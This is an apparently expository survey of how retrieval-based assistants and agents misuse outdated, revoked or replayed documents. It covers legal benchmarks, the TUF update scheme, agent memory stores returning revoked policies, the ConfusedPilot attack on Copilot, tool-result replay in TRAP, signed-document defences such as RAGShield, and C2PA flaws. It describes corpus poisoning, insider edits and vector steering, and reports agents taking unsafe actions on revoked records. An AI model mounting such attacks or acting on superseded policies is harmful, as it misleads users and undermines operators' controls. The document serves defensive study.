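The two scores are low largely because of how Cymbler and colleagues chose the questions. They dropped any question that a model had answered correctly in four attempts without documents. They also chose values that have since changed, so the current text lacks the right answer to 208 of the 209 questions. The scores therefore don't measure how often such errors occur in practice. In the introduction, the researchers claim that a leading model will reliably give today's corporate tax rate when asked for the 2018 rate, but they later explain that the test leaves out such famous rates because leading models have memorized them.

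The 98.3% figure is more useful because it shows that the same models can answer almost every question once the software finds the right version. The questions were fairly easy for the software, since each contained a date and 84% contained the article number.

People usually describe what happened rather than ask for an old version of a law. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, used a language model to write 312 questions of this kind about German statutes, and legal experts checked them. In one, a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking a judge, although one was available. The order was unlawful, but it would have been lawful under a rule that took effect that August. In another, an auditor's negligence in March 2020 costs a company €1.2 million. The law at the time capped the auditor's liability at €1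 million, so applying today's cap of €1.5 million would wrongly allow the full claim.

For 115 of the benchmark's questions, the law had changed after the model's training data ended, so the risk was using the old law. For the other 197, an earlier version governed at least part of the answer, so the risk was using the current law. The table gives the share of questions with a fully correct legal outcome. The last column gives results when the software took the date from the question and searched only the provisions in force on that date, using two different search methods.

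| Questions and model | No documents | Web search | Search limited by date |
|---|---|---|---|
| New law, ChatGPT-5.1 | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| New law, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% | 63% | 83–87% |
| Old law, one provision, ChatGPT-5.2 | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Old law, one provision, Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 64% | 79–81% |
| Old law, one provision, DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% | 40% | 44–50% |

Limiting the search by date helped with both kinds of question because it can exclude laws that are too new or too old. Accuracy fell substantially when the researchers removed the date limit for a subset of the questions. The scores without documents probably understate the models' legal knowledge, because the researchers instructed them to rely only on the legal texts provided, even when there were none. Without documents, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 25 of the 113 questions about a single old provision.

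Web search was less reliable. On questions where an earlier version of the law applied, it scored about 0.20 to 0.24 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, for events before late October 2014 than for more recent ones. Search engines tend to return current versions of statutes, which may explain the difference. Prior and colleagues found no significant difference of this kind in the other conditions and describe their evidence of a preference for recent law as mixed.

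Stronger evidence of that preference comes from China, where a new Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 51,956 court judgments from 2022 to 2024, half under the old statutes and half under the new code. They gave nine models the facts of sampled cases without any documents, and compared the provisions the models cited with those the court had applied. Every model scored above 70% on cases under the new code and below 25% on cases under the old law. Between 69% and 94% of the errors came from applying the new code to cases under the old law.

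The models had the relevant knowledge. In separate tests, they identified the statute a provision came from at least 88% of the time and correctly answered more than 80% of questions about the rules for choosing between old and new law. A brief reminder to consider when the events happened raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from about 14% to about 50%, but raised Claude Opus 4.6's only from about 2% to 11%. Huang and colleagues tried the reminder only on old-law cases, so some of the gain may have come from the models becoming more likely to choose old law in general, which would cause errors in new-law cases.

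The errors in these legal results can have the same cause as those found by Ahmed and colleagues, whose models followed old documents too readily, even though the two findings may appear to conflict. In both cases, the model does not reliably check which rule was in force at the time that matters. It tends to follow an old document if given one, and to answer with the current law if given only that law or no document at all.

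### Choosing by period of validity

A better rule than "prefer the newest" uses two dates for each version of a document, the day it took effect and the day it stopped applying. If t is the date that matters for the question, the system should choose the version for which:

start ≤ t < end

Suppose the shop honours the terms in force on the day of sale. A customer bought a coat 95 days ago and brought it back 40 days later, but the shop refused a refund. The current policy seems to justify the refusal because it allows only 30 days, but it took effect 90 days ago, after the sale. The policy in force on the day of sale allowed 60 days, so the shop owes her the refund. The current policy gives the wrong answer even though it is genuine, unaltered and correctly dated.

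The newest version may not have taken effect yet. The French corpus contains articles that take effect as late as 2031, and the building-rules assistant in He's thesis sometimes described a future rule as current. A document's date also doesn't show when its contents are true. *NuggetIndex* (2026) points out that a document from 2023 may discuss events of 2020, and one from 2018 may contain a fact that stayed true until 2022.

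Sometimes the newest relevant document never reaches the model. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) gives the example of a security flaw and a later release note announcing the fix. In a corpus of 2,300 documents, the note ranked 420th for a question about the flaw because it was worded as a release announcement. The system found the original warning and answered that no fix existed. If the operator had recorded the fix alongside the warning, the system could have answered correctly without finding the note.

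Even when documents have validity dates, t still has to be chosen, which can take legal judgement. The German system automatically extracted a date from the question, but a dispute may involve a contract, a breach and a trial in different years. *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures* (2025) describes negligence cases in which the court must judge a doctor by the medical knowledge available at the time of treatment, not at the time of the trial. New law can also apply to earlier events by exception, as China's code sometimes does. The end date usually has to come from the issuer, so a system that is not notified of a withdrawal will keep treating the old document as valid.

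## Old records presented again as current

If a system misses that a record has been withdrawn, an attacker can exploit this by presenting the record again. This is called replay, and it is a long-standing problem in computer security. In the classic example, an attacker records a customer's genuine order to a bank, such as "pay Ann £100", and sends it again a week later without having to forge anything.

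Better record maintenance can fix an accidental failure, such as a copy that remains after an operator deletes the original. Stopping deliberate replay requires a check that still works when someone keeps supplying old documents.

### Why a signature check passes

Suppose the shop signs its refund policies. Version 3 allows 60 days, and version 4, which replaced it, allows 30. A digital signature is a code that the shop computes from a document with a secret key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key:

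verify(K, m, σ) = valid or invalid

The signature check uses only the shop's public key, the document and its signature. None of these changes for version 3 when the shop issues version 4, so version 3 still passes. If someone puts version 3 back on the help pages, a chatbot that checks only signatures will accept it and give the outdated answer, "60 days".

Four safeguards can expose the old version:

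| Safeguard | How it stops version 3 | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Remembered version number | The software has already accepted version 4 and refuses anything lower | A new installation has nothing to remember |
| Expiry date | Version 3 contains a signed end date, and the software refuses it afterwards | Version 3 still passes until that date |
| One-time challenge | The software sends the shop a new random number, and the shop signs a reply containing that number and the current version | The shop needs a server that can sign replies at any time |
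| Signed list of current documents | The list includes version 4 and omits version 3 | An attacker can replay an old list |

The one-time challenge detects a replayed reply because the recording contains the wrong random number. The list needs its own protection, usually a version number and an expiry date.

### Rollback and freeze attacks

Software publishers have faced this problem for years, because old versions of a program have genuine signatures and often contain known security flaws. In a rollback attack, the attacker gives a computer an older version than the one it already has. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps sending the computer files it has already received, so it does not detect newer versions.

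Checking each version number against the last one seen prevents a rollback to an older version, but it doesn't prevent a freeze. If the chatbot last fetched the policy when version 3 was current, an attacker who controls its connection can keep serving version 3 after newer versions are published, and the check won't detect this because the number never goes down.

The Update Framework (TUF), an open specification for distributing software updates, combines several of these safeguards. It divides the publisher's information among four signed files:

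- The root file lists the keys that may sign the other files.
- The targets file lists the available downloads, with a hash of each.
- The snapshot file gives the current version number of the targets file, or of several if the publisher has split it up.
- The timestamp file identifies the current snapshot and expires after a short time, such as a day.

Each file has a version number and an expiry date. After checking for new keys, the computer fetches the timestamp file and rejects it if it has expired or has a lower version number than the last one accepted. It then checks that the snapshot matches the timestamp file, the targets file matches the snapshot, and the download matches its hash.

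The version numbers stop rollbacks, and the short life of the timestamp file limits how long a freeze can last. An attacker can hide version 4 only until the last timestamp file expires. After that, the computer can detect that its information is out of date, but not what has changed. The snapshot also prevents an attacker from combining files from different releases.

### What carries over to a document corpus

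The shop could publish its policies in much the same way. The software that fills the corpus would fetch the signed list, find that version 4 had replaced version 3, and stop answering refund questions if the list expired.

A computer normally needs only the newest version of a program, but the chatbot may still need version 3 of the policy for earlier purchases. The shop's list should therefore include the dates when each policy applies.

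TUF also relies on publishers to number and sign their releases. A corpus may contain documents from hundreds of issuers, most of whom do neither, and a new document may replace only one paragraph of an old one.

TUF checks whole files, but a retriever returns chunks, summaries or descriptions made from them. If the operator removes version 3 but leaves a summary of it in the index, the model can still receive "60 days". In a test by He using building regulations, text from unapproved documents reached the model through descriptions in a graph.

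### Records that a memory store has marked invalid

*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tests whether marking a record invalid keeps it from reaching the model. The paper studies agent memory systems, which save facts from an AI agent's earlier work and retrieve them for later tasks. Many of these systems use soft revocation, which marks an outdated fact invalid without deleting it, so that an operator can audit past decisions or check what applied on an earlier date. The study involves no attacker, since the organization itself wrote both the old policy and the new one.

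The researchers tested five systems: Graphiti, Zep (which shares Graphiti's engine), mem0, langmem and cognee. They wrote nine scenarios, each with a revoked record that permitted something harmful and a current policy that prohibited it. In one, the revoked policy allowed a software release with a single reviewer's approval. In another, it let staff send personal data to outside vendors.

The researchers loaded the two records in one of two ways. In direct insertion, they wrote both in the system's own format, including any mark of revocation. In indirect insertion, they supplied ordinary text describing the change, and the system had to infer that the old policy no longer applied. An ordinary question then triggered a search, usually for the ten most similar records. The agent received the text of the results without their dates or status, and chose between a safe and an unsafe action.

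| System | Direct insertion | Revocations recorded after indirect insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | Returned the revoked record every time | 4 of 9 |
| Zep | Not possible | 6 of 9, but hidden from applications |
| mem0 | Withheld the revoked record by default | 0 of 9 |
| langmem and cognee | Deleted the old record | 0 of 9 |

The claim in the paper's abstract that no system enforces revocation by default is too strong, because mem0 withheld expired records until the researchers switched off its filter. But the filter was of little use after indirect insertion, because mem0 had not recorded that the old policy was revoked.

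The main results come from direct insertion on Graphiti and on mem0 with the filter off. Nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, made each decision ten times. Both systems always ranked the revoked record above its replacement, perhaps because the revoked record was worded more absolutely. Agents chose the unsafe action in 44.2% of trials on Graphiti and 42.1% on mem0. The rate ranged from 15% for Grok-4-Fast to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the more capable models were not consistently safer.

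These rates are weak evidence of whether a model can recognize an outdated policy, because the prompt contained two contradictory policies and didn't indicate which was current. The models in the test of 317 reversals had a similar problem when the prompt gave dates but not the date the old advice lapsed. In Shen and colleagues' scenarios, the new policy was never the more permissive one, so a model could score perfectly by always choosing the more cautious policy. The researchers therefore couldn't measure how often that caution would be wrong.

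An explicit rule against the unsafe action seemed to help. Agents took the action in 12.9% of trials in the five scenarios whose instructions included such a rule, and in 81.0% in the four without one. But the two groups contained different tasks, and the models might have refused some of the prohibited ones, such as deleting audit logs, even without a rule. One scenario, about deleting backups, accounted for 83 of the 116 unsafe actions taken despite a rule.

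### Filtering before the agent reads

Shen and colleagues compared several defences on the two systems that returned the revoked record:

| Defence | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Instruction to disregard superseded facts | 37.2% |
| Check on the chosen action | 18.1% |
| Filter that removes records marked revoked | 0% |
| The researchers' own guard | 0% |

The instruction did little because the agent couldn't tell which fact had been superseded. The check on the chosen action worked better, but the researchers had given it the text of the revoked policies, which a real checker might not have. The filter removed the problem using information already in the store. On mem0, changing that setting turned 39 of the 81 combinations of scenario and model from safe to unsafe, and none from unsafe to safe.

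The guard is software that sits between the agent and its memory. It first removes any records that the store has marked revoked, just as the filter does. It then looks for contradictions among the rest, which can help when the store has recorded no revocation. Two records must first share enough vocabulary:

overlap = number of shared words / number of words in the shorter record

The calculation ignores common words and treats different forms of a word as the same. If the overlap is at least 0.45, the guard checks for opposite terms, different numbers or a difference in negation. When it finds one, it withholds the older record. If it can't determine which record is older, it keeps both and reports the conflict.

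An earlier version of the guard assumed that the record listed first was the newer one. When a store supplied no dates, the guard withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%. Search results are ordered by relevance, so their order doesn't show which record is newer.

After indirect insertion, the guard reduced unsafe actions on Zep from 364 to 315 out of 810, but they rose slightly on Graphiti, from 81 to 83, and on cognee, from 44 to 53. Across all configurations, the guard wrongly withheld 22 of 132 current records. It could make the same mistake with a 30-day refund policy and a 60-day exchange policy, because they use similar words and different numbers even though both are in force.

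A deliberate replay could also make the guard withhold the current policy, version 4. If someone entered version 3 again today, the store might give it today's date and not mark it as revoked. The guard would then treat version 4 as the older of two conflicting records. The researchers did not test this because their study has no attacker.

### Decisions based on a revoked record

Even a perfect filter removes only the revoked record but leaves the conclusions an agent has already drawn from it. Shen and colleagues tested this on Graphiti. They saved an agent's unsafe decision to memory and gave a related task to a new agent, with the filter switched on.

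When the researchers wrote the decision directly into the store, the new agent acted unsafely in 72% of runs, and the rate rose to 83% by the third follow-up task. When they used Graphiti's normal process for adding text, only 22 of 358 decisions remained in the store as current records, and the rate of unsafe actions was 8–13%. The risk depends heavily on whether an application deliberately records what its agents decide. If the shop's chatbot saved a note that it had promised a customer 60 days, deleting version 3 would not delete the note.

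A second agent drawing on the same memory was also a poor check on the first. When one agent had chosen the unsafe action, a reviewer with its own question chose it too in 96% of cases, and in 82% without the first agent's saved decision. The researchers attribute the agreement to the shared memory, but each run also seems to have used one model for both roles, which may explain some of it.

In another test, the agents had simulated tools and could take several steps. They used a dangerous tool in 62 of 360 runs. A safeguard that blocked dangerous commands did not change that number, because the revoked policy also led agents to take actions that the safeguard did not classify as dangerous. Filtering the memory first reduced the number to 8.

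### Retrieval that keeps track of versions

Version-aware retrieval tries to avoid these errors by recording how the versions of a document or fact are related. Shen and colleagues describe three approaches. VersionRAG keeps a graph of each document's versions and the changes between them, so it can answer from a particular version. On a benchmark of documents with several versions, conventional retrieval answered 58% of questions correctly and a standard graph-based method answered 64%, so a graph alone isn't enough.

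When a new statement gives a different value for a fact, MemStrata's fixed rule is to mark the old value invalid and exclude it from retrieval. This is the step Graphiti left out. MemStrata's record is "bi-temporal", meaning it tracks both when a fact was true and when the system learned of it. Such a record could keep the shop's old policy for past purchases while excluding it from answers about today's. But entering version 3 again could produce a wrong result under this rule, just as it could with the guard.

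ConflictRAG uses a trained classifier to find contradictions and sort them into factual disagreements, changes over time and differences of opinion. It then ranks the sources by criteria such as authority and recency. It takes both from the text itself, so a forger can fake them.

### Deleted documents that Copilot still used

*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) showed that Copilot for Microsoft 365, an assistant that answers from a company's own files, may still use a document for a while after it is deleted. Copilot searched an index of those files that the service refreshed periodically, so a deleted document could remain available until the next refresh.

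The attacker in this study is an employee who can share documents with colleagues. The employee shares a false sales report, waits for Copilot to index it and then deletes it. When a manager asks about sales, Copilot repeats the false figures and cites the report. The link no longer works, so the manager can't open the report or easily find out who wrote it.

The attacker exploits a failure to delete. This is not a replay in the strict sense, because the false report was never genuine. The same failure could affect an honest shop that took version 3 off its site, because its chatbot would keep answering "60 days" until the index was updated.

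The delay can also expose secrets. If an employee shares a confidential file by mistake and withdraws access a minute later, Copilot may already have indexed its contents. RoyChowdhury and colleagues note that Copilot's final compliance check did not test whether the information came from a deleted document.

These findings describe Copilot in 2024, so they can't establish how long a deleted file stays available today. An operator can measure the delay by deleting a harmless test document and repeating a question about it until the answer changes. The operator should also repeat the test with an edited document, since the old wording may remain in the index.

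### Genuine tool results in the wrong task

Agents also act on results from software tools, such as an order's status or a manager's approval. *TRAP* tests what happens when a genuine result turns up in a task where it isn't valid. In its main example, an agent is supposed to cancel order 2941 but receives the status of order 1837 from an earlier task, and cancels order 1837.

Its benchmark, ReplayBench, covers 19 kinds of work and four types of replay:

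- **Cross-task:** the agent uses a result about one order, file or person in a task about another.
- **Stale context:** the agent relies on an approval or other result after the circumstances have changed.
- **Duplicate effect:** an old result leads the agent to repeat something it has already done, such as making a payment.
- **Out of order:** results arrive in a sequence that doesn't match the events that produced them.

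The main test covered cross-task replay in seven kinds of work, with ten trials for each combination of model, agent framework and task. The frameworks, which connect a model to its tools, were LlamaIndex, LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK. A separate program checked whether the agent had left the stored data in the wrong state, which happened in 64.9% of trials on average.

| Model | Trials that ended in the wrong state |
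|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 84.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 71.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 21.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.9% |

The choice of framework made much less difference, with averages between 60.7% and 68.6%. The paper also gives a rate of 98.9% for the full benchmark, but that figure covers only one of the eight models, GPT-5.5, running in LlamaIndex.

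A model that resisted cross-task replay could still act on stale results. In a file-sharing task, Qwen3.8-Max never acted on a result about the wrong file, but it always acted on an outdated result about the right one. Of the 24 combinations of model and framework, 22 failed every trial with stale results. Stale results lack an obvious warning sign like the mismatched file name that can reveal a cross-task replay.

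GPT-5.5 made the error in 100% of trials without extra information, 20% with a notice that the earlier authorization had been revoked, and 60% with labels showing that a result was very old. Each figure comes from only ten trials.

Agents that resisted hidden instructions could still be misled by replayed results. In email and file-sharing tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro acted wrongly on every replayed result. When the researchers added an explicit instruction to act on the wrong item, it made none of these errors. The instruction may have alerted the model to a manipulation that the unaltered result did not reveal.

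Three checks in the surrounding software eliminated the errors in tests with GPT-5.5, without blocking legitimate actions. The first accepts a result only if its identifier matches the request the agent just made. The second lets each result authorize only one action. The third compares the current version of the stored data with the version when the tool produced the result. Checking only that the result concerned the right file did not prevent duplicate actions, because the file was the same both times.

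*TRAP* assumes either an attacker who can redirect results or a fault that has the same effect. Both of its examples from real software are faults. In one, a bug in a widely used software kit for connecting models to tools could send a correct response to the wrong client.

### Scoring the rejection of old versions

A test of protection against old versions needs to measure two kinds of mistake:

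missed old versions = old versions accepted / old versions presented

wrongful rejections = current versions rejected / current versions presented

As in SearchGEO, counting only the first mistake would reward a system for rejecting everything.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, designed a test of this kind for a system that attaches a "receipt" to each claim an agent makes. The receipt identifies the passage behind the claim, the document's version, and the steps the agent took. The test identifies old versions by comparing the document's hash with a list of current versions, so someone must keep that list up to date. The researchers simulated an attacker who tampers with saved records, and they also served old documents to the agent. They assumed that the software recording the agent's actions was trustworthy.

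The best configuration rejected 189 of 190 old versions, or 99.5%. The researchers paired these cases with 190 current ones to measure wrongful rejection but did not report the rate. They reported no wrongful rejections in a separate test, in which 128 receipts had the wrong document version substituted. The agent also succeeded on ordinary tasks about as often with the system (74.5%) as without it (74.2%), so the system probably did not reject current documents often.

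Hu and colleagues present these values as measured, but they are hard to verify. The paper doesn't name the model that ran the agent, and the materials it describes let others rerun only a small two-event example. The rejection rates for the three other configurations that issued receipts (96.48%, 98.26% and 99.13%) also don't correspond to whole numbers of cases, either out of the stated 190 or out of the 570 from pooling the three repeat runs. The paper may have used different totals for those configurations, but it doesn't list any. Until someone reproduces the results, the pairing of old and current versions is more useful than the reported rates.

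## Signed documents and controlled admission: RAGShield

Requiring a signature could have kept the outsider's forged notice out of the corpus, because the outsider doesn't have the shop's key. Checking documents on entry doesn't depend on the user's question, so one rejection protects every answer the document could have affected. But a signature can't show that the shop has withdrawn version 3 of its refund policy.

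Few researchers work on this stage. The survey by Xu and colleagues found 42 papers on tampering with the corpus and only 4 on protecting it at this stage. It also counted 31 attacks aimed at records or future questions the attacker doesn't know in advance, and only 2 defences built for that situation. These counts depend partly on selection, since a language model screened the papers down to 552 and experts then chose 132. But the selection would have had to be very lopsided to create a gap of ten to one.

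### How a signed document enters the corpus

An attestation is a signed statement about a document's origin or handling that software can verify. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) presents a defence for government chatbots that blocks any document without a valid attestation. The first version of the paper appeared in April 2026, and a later version focuses on the narrower problem of altered numbers. Kapelinski and Kreutz, in *RAGtrap*, describe the first version as combining signed attestations, retrieval weighted by trust in the source, and a check for contradictions between sources.

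The process might begin when the shop issues version 4 of its policy. The shop's software computes a hash of the policy and signs a short statement containing the hash and the shop's name. The software that fills the chatbot's corpus then computes the hash again, compares it with the one in the statement, and checks the signature against the public key it holds for the shop. If either check fails, the policy stays out of the corpus. This is similar to He's list of approved building regulations, except that somebody had to approve each file on that list. With signatures, the operator approves the shop's key once, and the software can then admit whatever the shop signs.

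Some operators will also want to admit unsigned documents but give them less weight. Suppose a system multiplies each similarity score by a trust level, 1.0 for the shop and 0.5 for an unknown source. The forged notice drops from 0.88 to 0.44, well below the current policy at 0.82. But the shop also signed the withdrawn policy, which keeps its score of 0.84 and ranks first, so weighting by trust doesn't help with replay.

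The answer also needs a trust level based on its sources. If the chatbot combines a signed policy with an unsigned forum post, the cautious choice is to give the whole answer the post's lower level, because one false passage is enough to make the answer wrong. A system that uses trust levels only to rank passages loses them once the passages are in the prompt.

The contradiction check covers documents that have a valid signature but may be wrong. If a newly signed page gives a refund period of 90 days and the shop's other pages give 30, the software can hold the new page back until someone reviews it.

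### An insider with a valid key

According to Kapelinski and Kreutz, the first version of RAGShield reported an attack success rate of 0.0% against five kinds of adversary and 17.5% for an insider who edits a document already in the corpus. An employee who changes "30 days" to "90 days" and signs the result produces a false document that passes every signature check.

In the later version, Patil states as a formal result that checking only signatures is no better than having no defence against an insider with a valid key. Similarity filters don't help much either. Changing a tax deduction from $15,000 to $65,000 left the passage's vector almost unchanged (cosine similarity 0.9998), because the passage was still about the same deduction.

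The later version therefore extracts the numbers and compares them directly. It uses text patterns to find dollar amounts and percentages, identifies what each refers to (such as the standard deduction for a single filer), and stores them in a registry. If three sources give $15,000 for that deduction and a new document gives $15,500, the software blocks the new document.

Patil tested this on 2,742 passages from five publications of the US tax agency, the IRS. RAGShield flagged all 430 altered values, while a similarity-based filter missed 82% of them. The result is limited because Patil altered only values that appeared in at least two passages. Of the registry's 199 distinct claims, 86 met that condition. The other 113 may have had no second value to compare with an edited one. A shop that states its refund period on a single page could have the same problem.

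The sources were also not fully independent. They were passages from one agency's publications, and two sections of the same publication could count as separate sources. An insider who can edit one section can probably edit the other.

A smaller test mixed 12 passages in the style of government documents with 1,000 from Natural Questions. RAGShield again missed none of 100 attacks, while three published defences missed 88–90%. Those defences flag suspicious or outlying passages, so they tend to miss a passage in which only one number has been changed. Patil rebuilt them from their papers, so the original software might do better.

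RAGShield wrongly rejected none of 100 harmless Natural Questions passages, but the passages contained no government figures for it to check, so the result is almost no evidence about false rejections. Genuine changes would be a harder test, because when an agency first announces a new deduction, every existing source contradicts the announcement, as it would a forgery.

RAGShield tries to separate the two with a calendar of when agencies normally change their figures. IRS values, for example, come out in October or November and take effect on 1 January. The calendar gave the right result in all eight of Patil's tests, which is too few to establish a false rejection rate. The calendar can't flag an insider who waits until November to change a figure. A shop may change its refund policy on any day, so its operator would have to confirm each change through some other channel.

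An attacker who knows how the software finds numbers can also write them in forms it may miss. Patil tried seven such forms, and about 31% of the altered values got through, all because the software didn't recognize them as numbers. Patil argues that such wording makes the answering model less likely to repeat the false value. That is plausible for "103.3% of the prior year amount", which requires arithmetic, but less so for "fifteen thousand five hundred dollars", which a current model can easily read.

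### How far a small unattested share can reach

If each answer depends on one document and the retriever picks that document at random, the attack success rate can't exceed the share of unattested documents in the corpus. Under those conditions, an operator who lets unattested documents make up 1% of the corpus puts at most 1% of the answers at risk.

Both assumptions fail in practice. If the prompt contains ten passages and a single false one is enough to decide the answer, random selection already gives:

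1 − 0.99^10 = 9.6%

Attackers write their passages to match the question, so selection isn't random either. Zou and colleagues planted texts that made up 0.02% of the corpus but determined the answers to 97% of the questions.

The rule also fails when the share is measured in the prompt instead of the corpus. Suppose nine attested passages give 30 days and one unattested passage gives 90. The unattested share is 10%, but if the model follows that passage every time, the attack success rate is 100%. CorruptRAG's single planted passage still succeeded on about 80% of questions when the system retrieved ten passages.

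An unattested share of zero stops outsiders who have no key, provided that the software rejects everything unsigned and nobody on the approved list signs a false document. The bound is useful at that extreme, but the attested share of a corpus doesn't measure how safe it is, even at 99%.

### What signatures and timestamps establish

As long as the issuer still controls the key, a valid signature shows who issued the refund policy and that it is unaltered, which settles the first two of the four questions. The signature doesn't make a statement true or make the shop an authority on other subjects. If the shop signs a page saying that the national consumer agency has approved its terms, the signature proves only that the shop made the claim.

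A signed document's date needs separate evidence, because the issuer can write any date before signing. An outside service can provide this evidence with a trusted timestamp. The issuer sends the service a hash of the document or signature, and the service signs the hash together with the current time. Anyone who trusts the service then knows that the document existed by that time.

This prevents backdating, because a forger who writes a policy today can't get an honest service to certify that it existed two years ago. But anyone can send the withdrawn policy to the service and get a genuine timestamp for today, which is more useful than backdating against a system that favours recent documents. The timestamp correctly shows that the policy existed today, but not when the shop wrote it or whether it still applies. If the shop puts the issue date and validity dates inside the signed text,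 an outsider can't change them without invalidating the signature.

### Claims and guarantees in C2PA

Much can go wrong between a sound signature and the assurance a user receives, as one media standard shows. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose participants include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, publishes rules for attaching a signed history to photos, videos and other files. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) analyses versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the standard.

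The specifications claim only that approved checking tools can detect tampering with the signed history and changes to the non-excluded parts of the file. Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that C2PA achieves neither, mainly because tools don't have to check whether a signing key's certificate has been revoked. In one case, a Nikon camera signed an image made by AI. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later one approved tool still reported the signature as valid. Another reported it as invalid, and neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

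The researchers also replaced timestamps without detection. In C2PA, the timestamp covers the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so an attacker can remove it and attach another. The tools display the new date without warning that it may not be the original. Attackers can also change parts of a file that are excluded from the signature. Google's Pixel 10 Pro stores a photo's location in an excluded part, and the researchers inserted a false location that a checking tool displayed.

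Strict checks can also reject genuine material. A signed image from the Arizona Secretary of State's pilot programme passed in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. Expired certificates are one cause of such failures. A chatbot that relied on such a check could exclude a genuine policy that is still in force.

Microsoft, which helped to found C2PA, had defended the approach three months earlier. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) say that validated provenance does not prove that content is true, and that trust depends on who signed it. They recommend showing the public only high-confidence results, updating lists of trusted signers after incidents, and linking the signed history to an invisible watermark. They also note that version 2.3 introduced security levels for signing certificates, so that a tool can distinguish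 a well-protected camera from a poorly protected one.

Both sides warn against relying too much on the results, but they disagree about whether the system is ready. Young and colleagues want platforms to display validated C2PA histories by default, while Golaszewski and colleagues advise against using them for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. The claim that C2PA fails all its goals seems harsh to me, because a signature still exposes changes to the protected parts by anyone without an accepted key. But the Nikon case shows that keys do get misused, and a checker that ignores revocation will keep accepting a misused key after it has been revoked.

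The same weakness would affect a corpus. If a thief signs a 90-day notice with the shop's stolen key, the shop can revoke the key, but this helps only if the chatbot's software checks for revocation. The operator also has to decide what happens to documents the shop signed before the theft. A reliable timestamp on each signature would help separate them from later forgeries.

### Signed text with manipulated vectors

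In *Signed but Steerable*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) studied small offline devices that receive their documents in signed packs. Computing vectors on these devices is slow, so the packs often include precomputed ones. The signature covers both the text and the vectors, but nothing proves that the vectors were computed from that text.

An insider at the publisher can exploit this without writing a false sentence. For example, they could leave every policy unchanged but give the shop's gift card page a vector close to questions about refunds. A reviewer would find nothing wrong with the text, but the chatbot would retrieve the gift card page when customers asked about refunds.

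The obvious check is to compute the vectors again and compare. Different processors and settings give slightly different results, however, so the device has to tolerate some deviation, and an attacker can use the same tolerance. Whether that is enough depends on how narrowly the right passage wins:

margin = angle from question to nearest wrong passage − angle from question to right passage

The attack works if the right passage is closer to the question than the nearest wrong one by less than the angle the device tolerates. Suppose the right passage is 41° from the question and the nearest wrong one is 46° away, a margin of 5°. If the device accepts vectors with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 to its own, the attacker can turn the wrong passage's vector by about 8° and rank it first. A limit of 0.999 allows a turn of less than 3°, so the right passage stays first.

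The table gives the share of questions open to this attack in SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, for two embedding models.

| Minimum similarity | Tolerated angle | BGE-M3 | MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99999 | 0.26° | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| 0.999 | 2.56° | 24.6% | 16.8% |
| 0.99 | 8.11° | 74.9% | 54.7% |
| 0.904 | 25.31° | 100% | 98.4% |

The researchers derived the last limit, which may look very loose, from honestly computed MiniLM vectors. When a Raspberry Pi computed the vectors with fast 8-bit arithmetic, accepting about 99.9% of them required a limit of 0.904.

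These percentages are for an attacker who knows the exact question and needs to fool the system on only that question. They exclude questions for which the right passage didn't rank first even without an attack. An attacker who knew the target passage and other questions about it, but not the user's wording, succeeded on 4.5% of BGE-M3 questions at the 0.999 limit and 81.2% at 0.904.

In a test of complete answers, the attacker added a note saying the requested information wasn't in the collection, and gave it a vector that brought it into the prompt. At the 0.904 limit, correct answers from a small language model on the Pi fell from 75% to 39%, and refusals rose from 13% to 50%. At a limit of 0.999, the note reached the prompt for only 2% of questions, and accuracy hardly changed. The study assumes the note had passed a text review, although an attentive reviewer might have objected to it.

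The simplest remedy is for the device to discard the supplied vectors and compute its own. The Pi took 73 seconds to do this for 1,745 passages using MiniLM at full precision. The larger BGE-M3 model had taken about 29 minutes for a similar collection. Most company systems compute their own vectors on faster machines and can easily avoid the problem.

Large databases often store vectors in compressed form, which creates a related difficulty. An audit that tolerates the compression error also tolerates tampering. In one common format, 60 manipulated vectors all passed this kind of audit, and 15 of them put the attacker's document first. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis recommend that the auditor compress its own freshly computed vectors and compare the resulting codes with the stored ones, allowing a difference only where rounding could explain it. The auditor then replaces the stored codes with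 its own. This method accepted every genuine vector in their samples on three platforms. Both researchers work for a company that develops software in this area, but they have released their code and data so others can check the results.

### Removing a compromised source

Admission checks will sometimes let a bad document through, and the records they create can then help with the clean-up. RAGtrap gives every chunk a signed record containing its address, its supplier, a hash of its text and the time of admission. If an analyst finds a false passage in an answer, the software looks up its hash and returns the supplier. It can then list and delete everything else from that supplier and refuse any new documents the supplier sends.

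The usual alternative is to delete every document that contains a false passage. Kapelinski and Kreutz compared the two methods on 206 documents, each with three planted passages. Deleting whole documents removed 1,290 chunks, of which 672 were harmless. RAGtrap removed only the 618 planted chunks. This result follows from the test's design, because the researchers had assigned all the planted passages to one supplier who had supplied nothing else.

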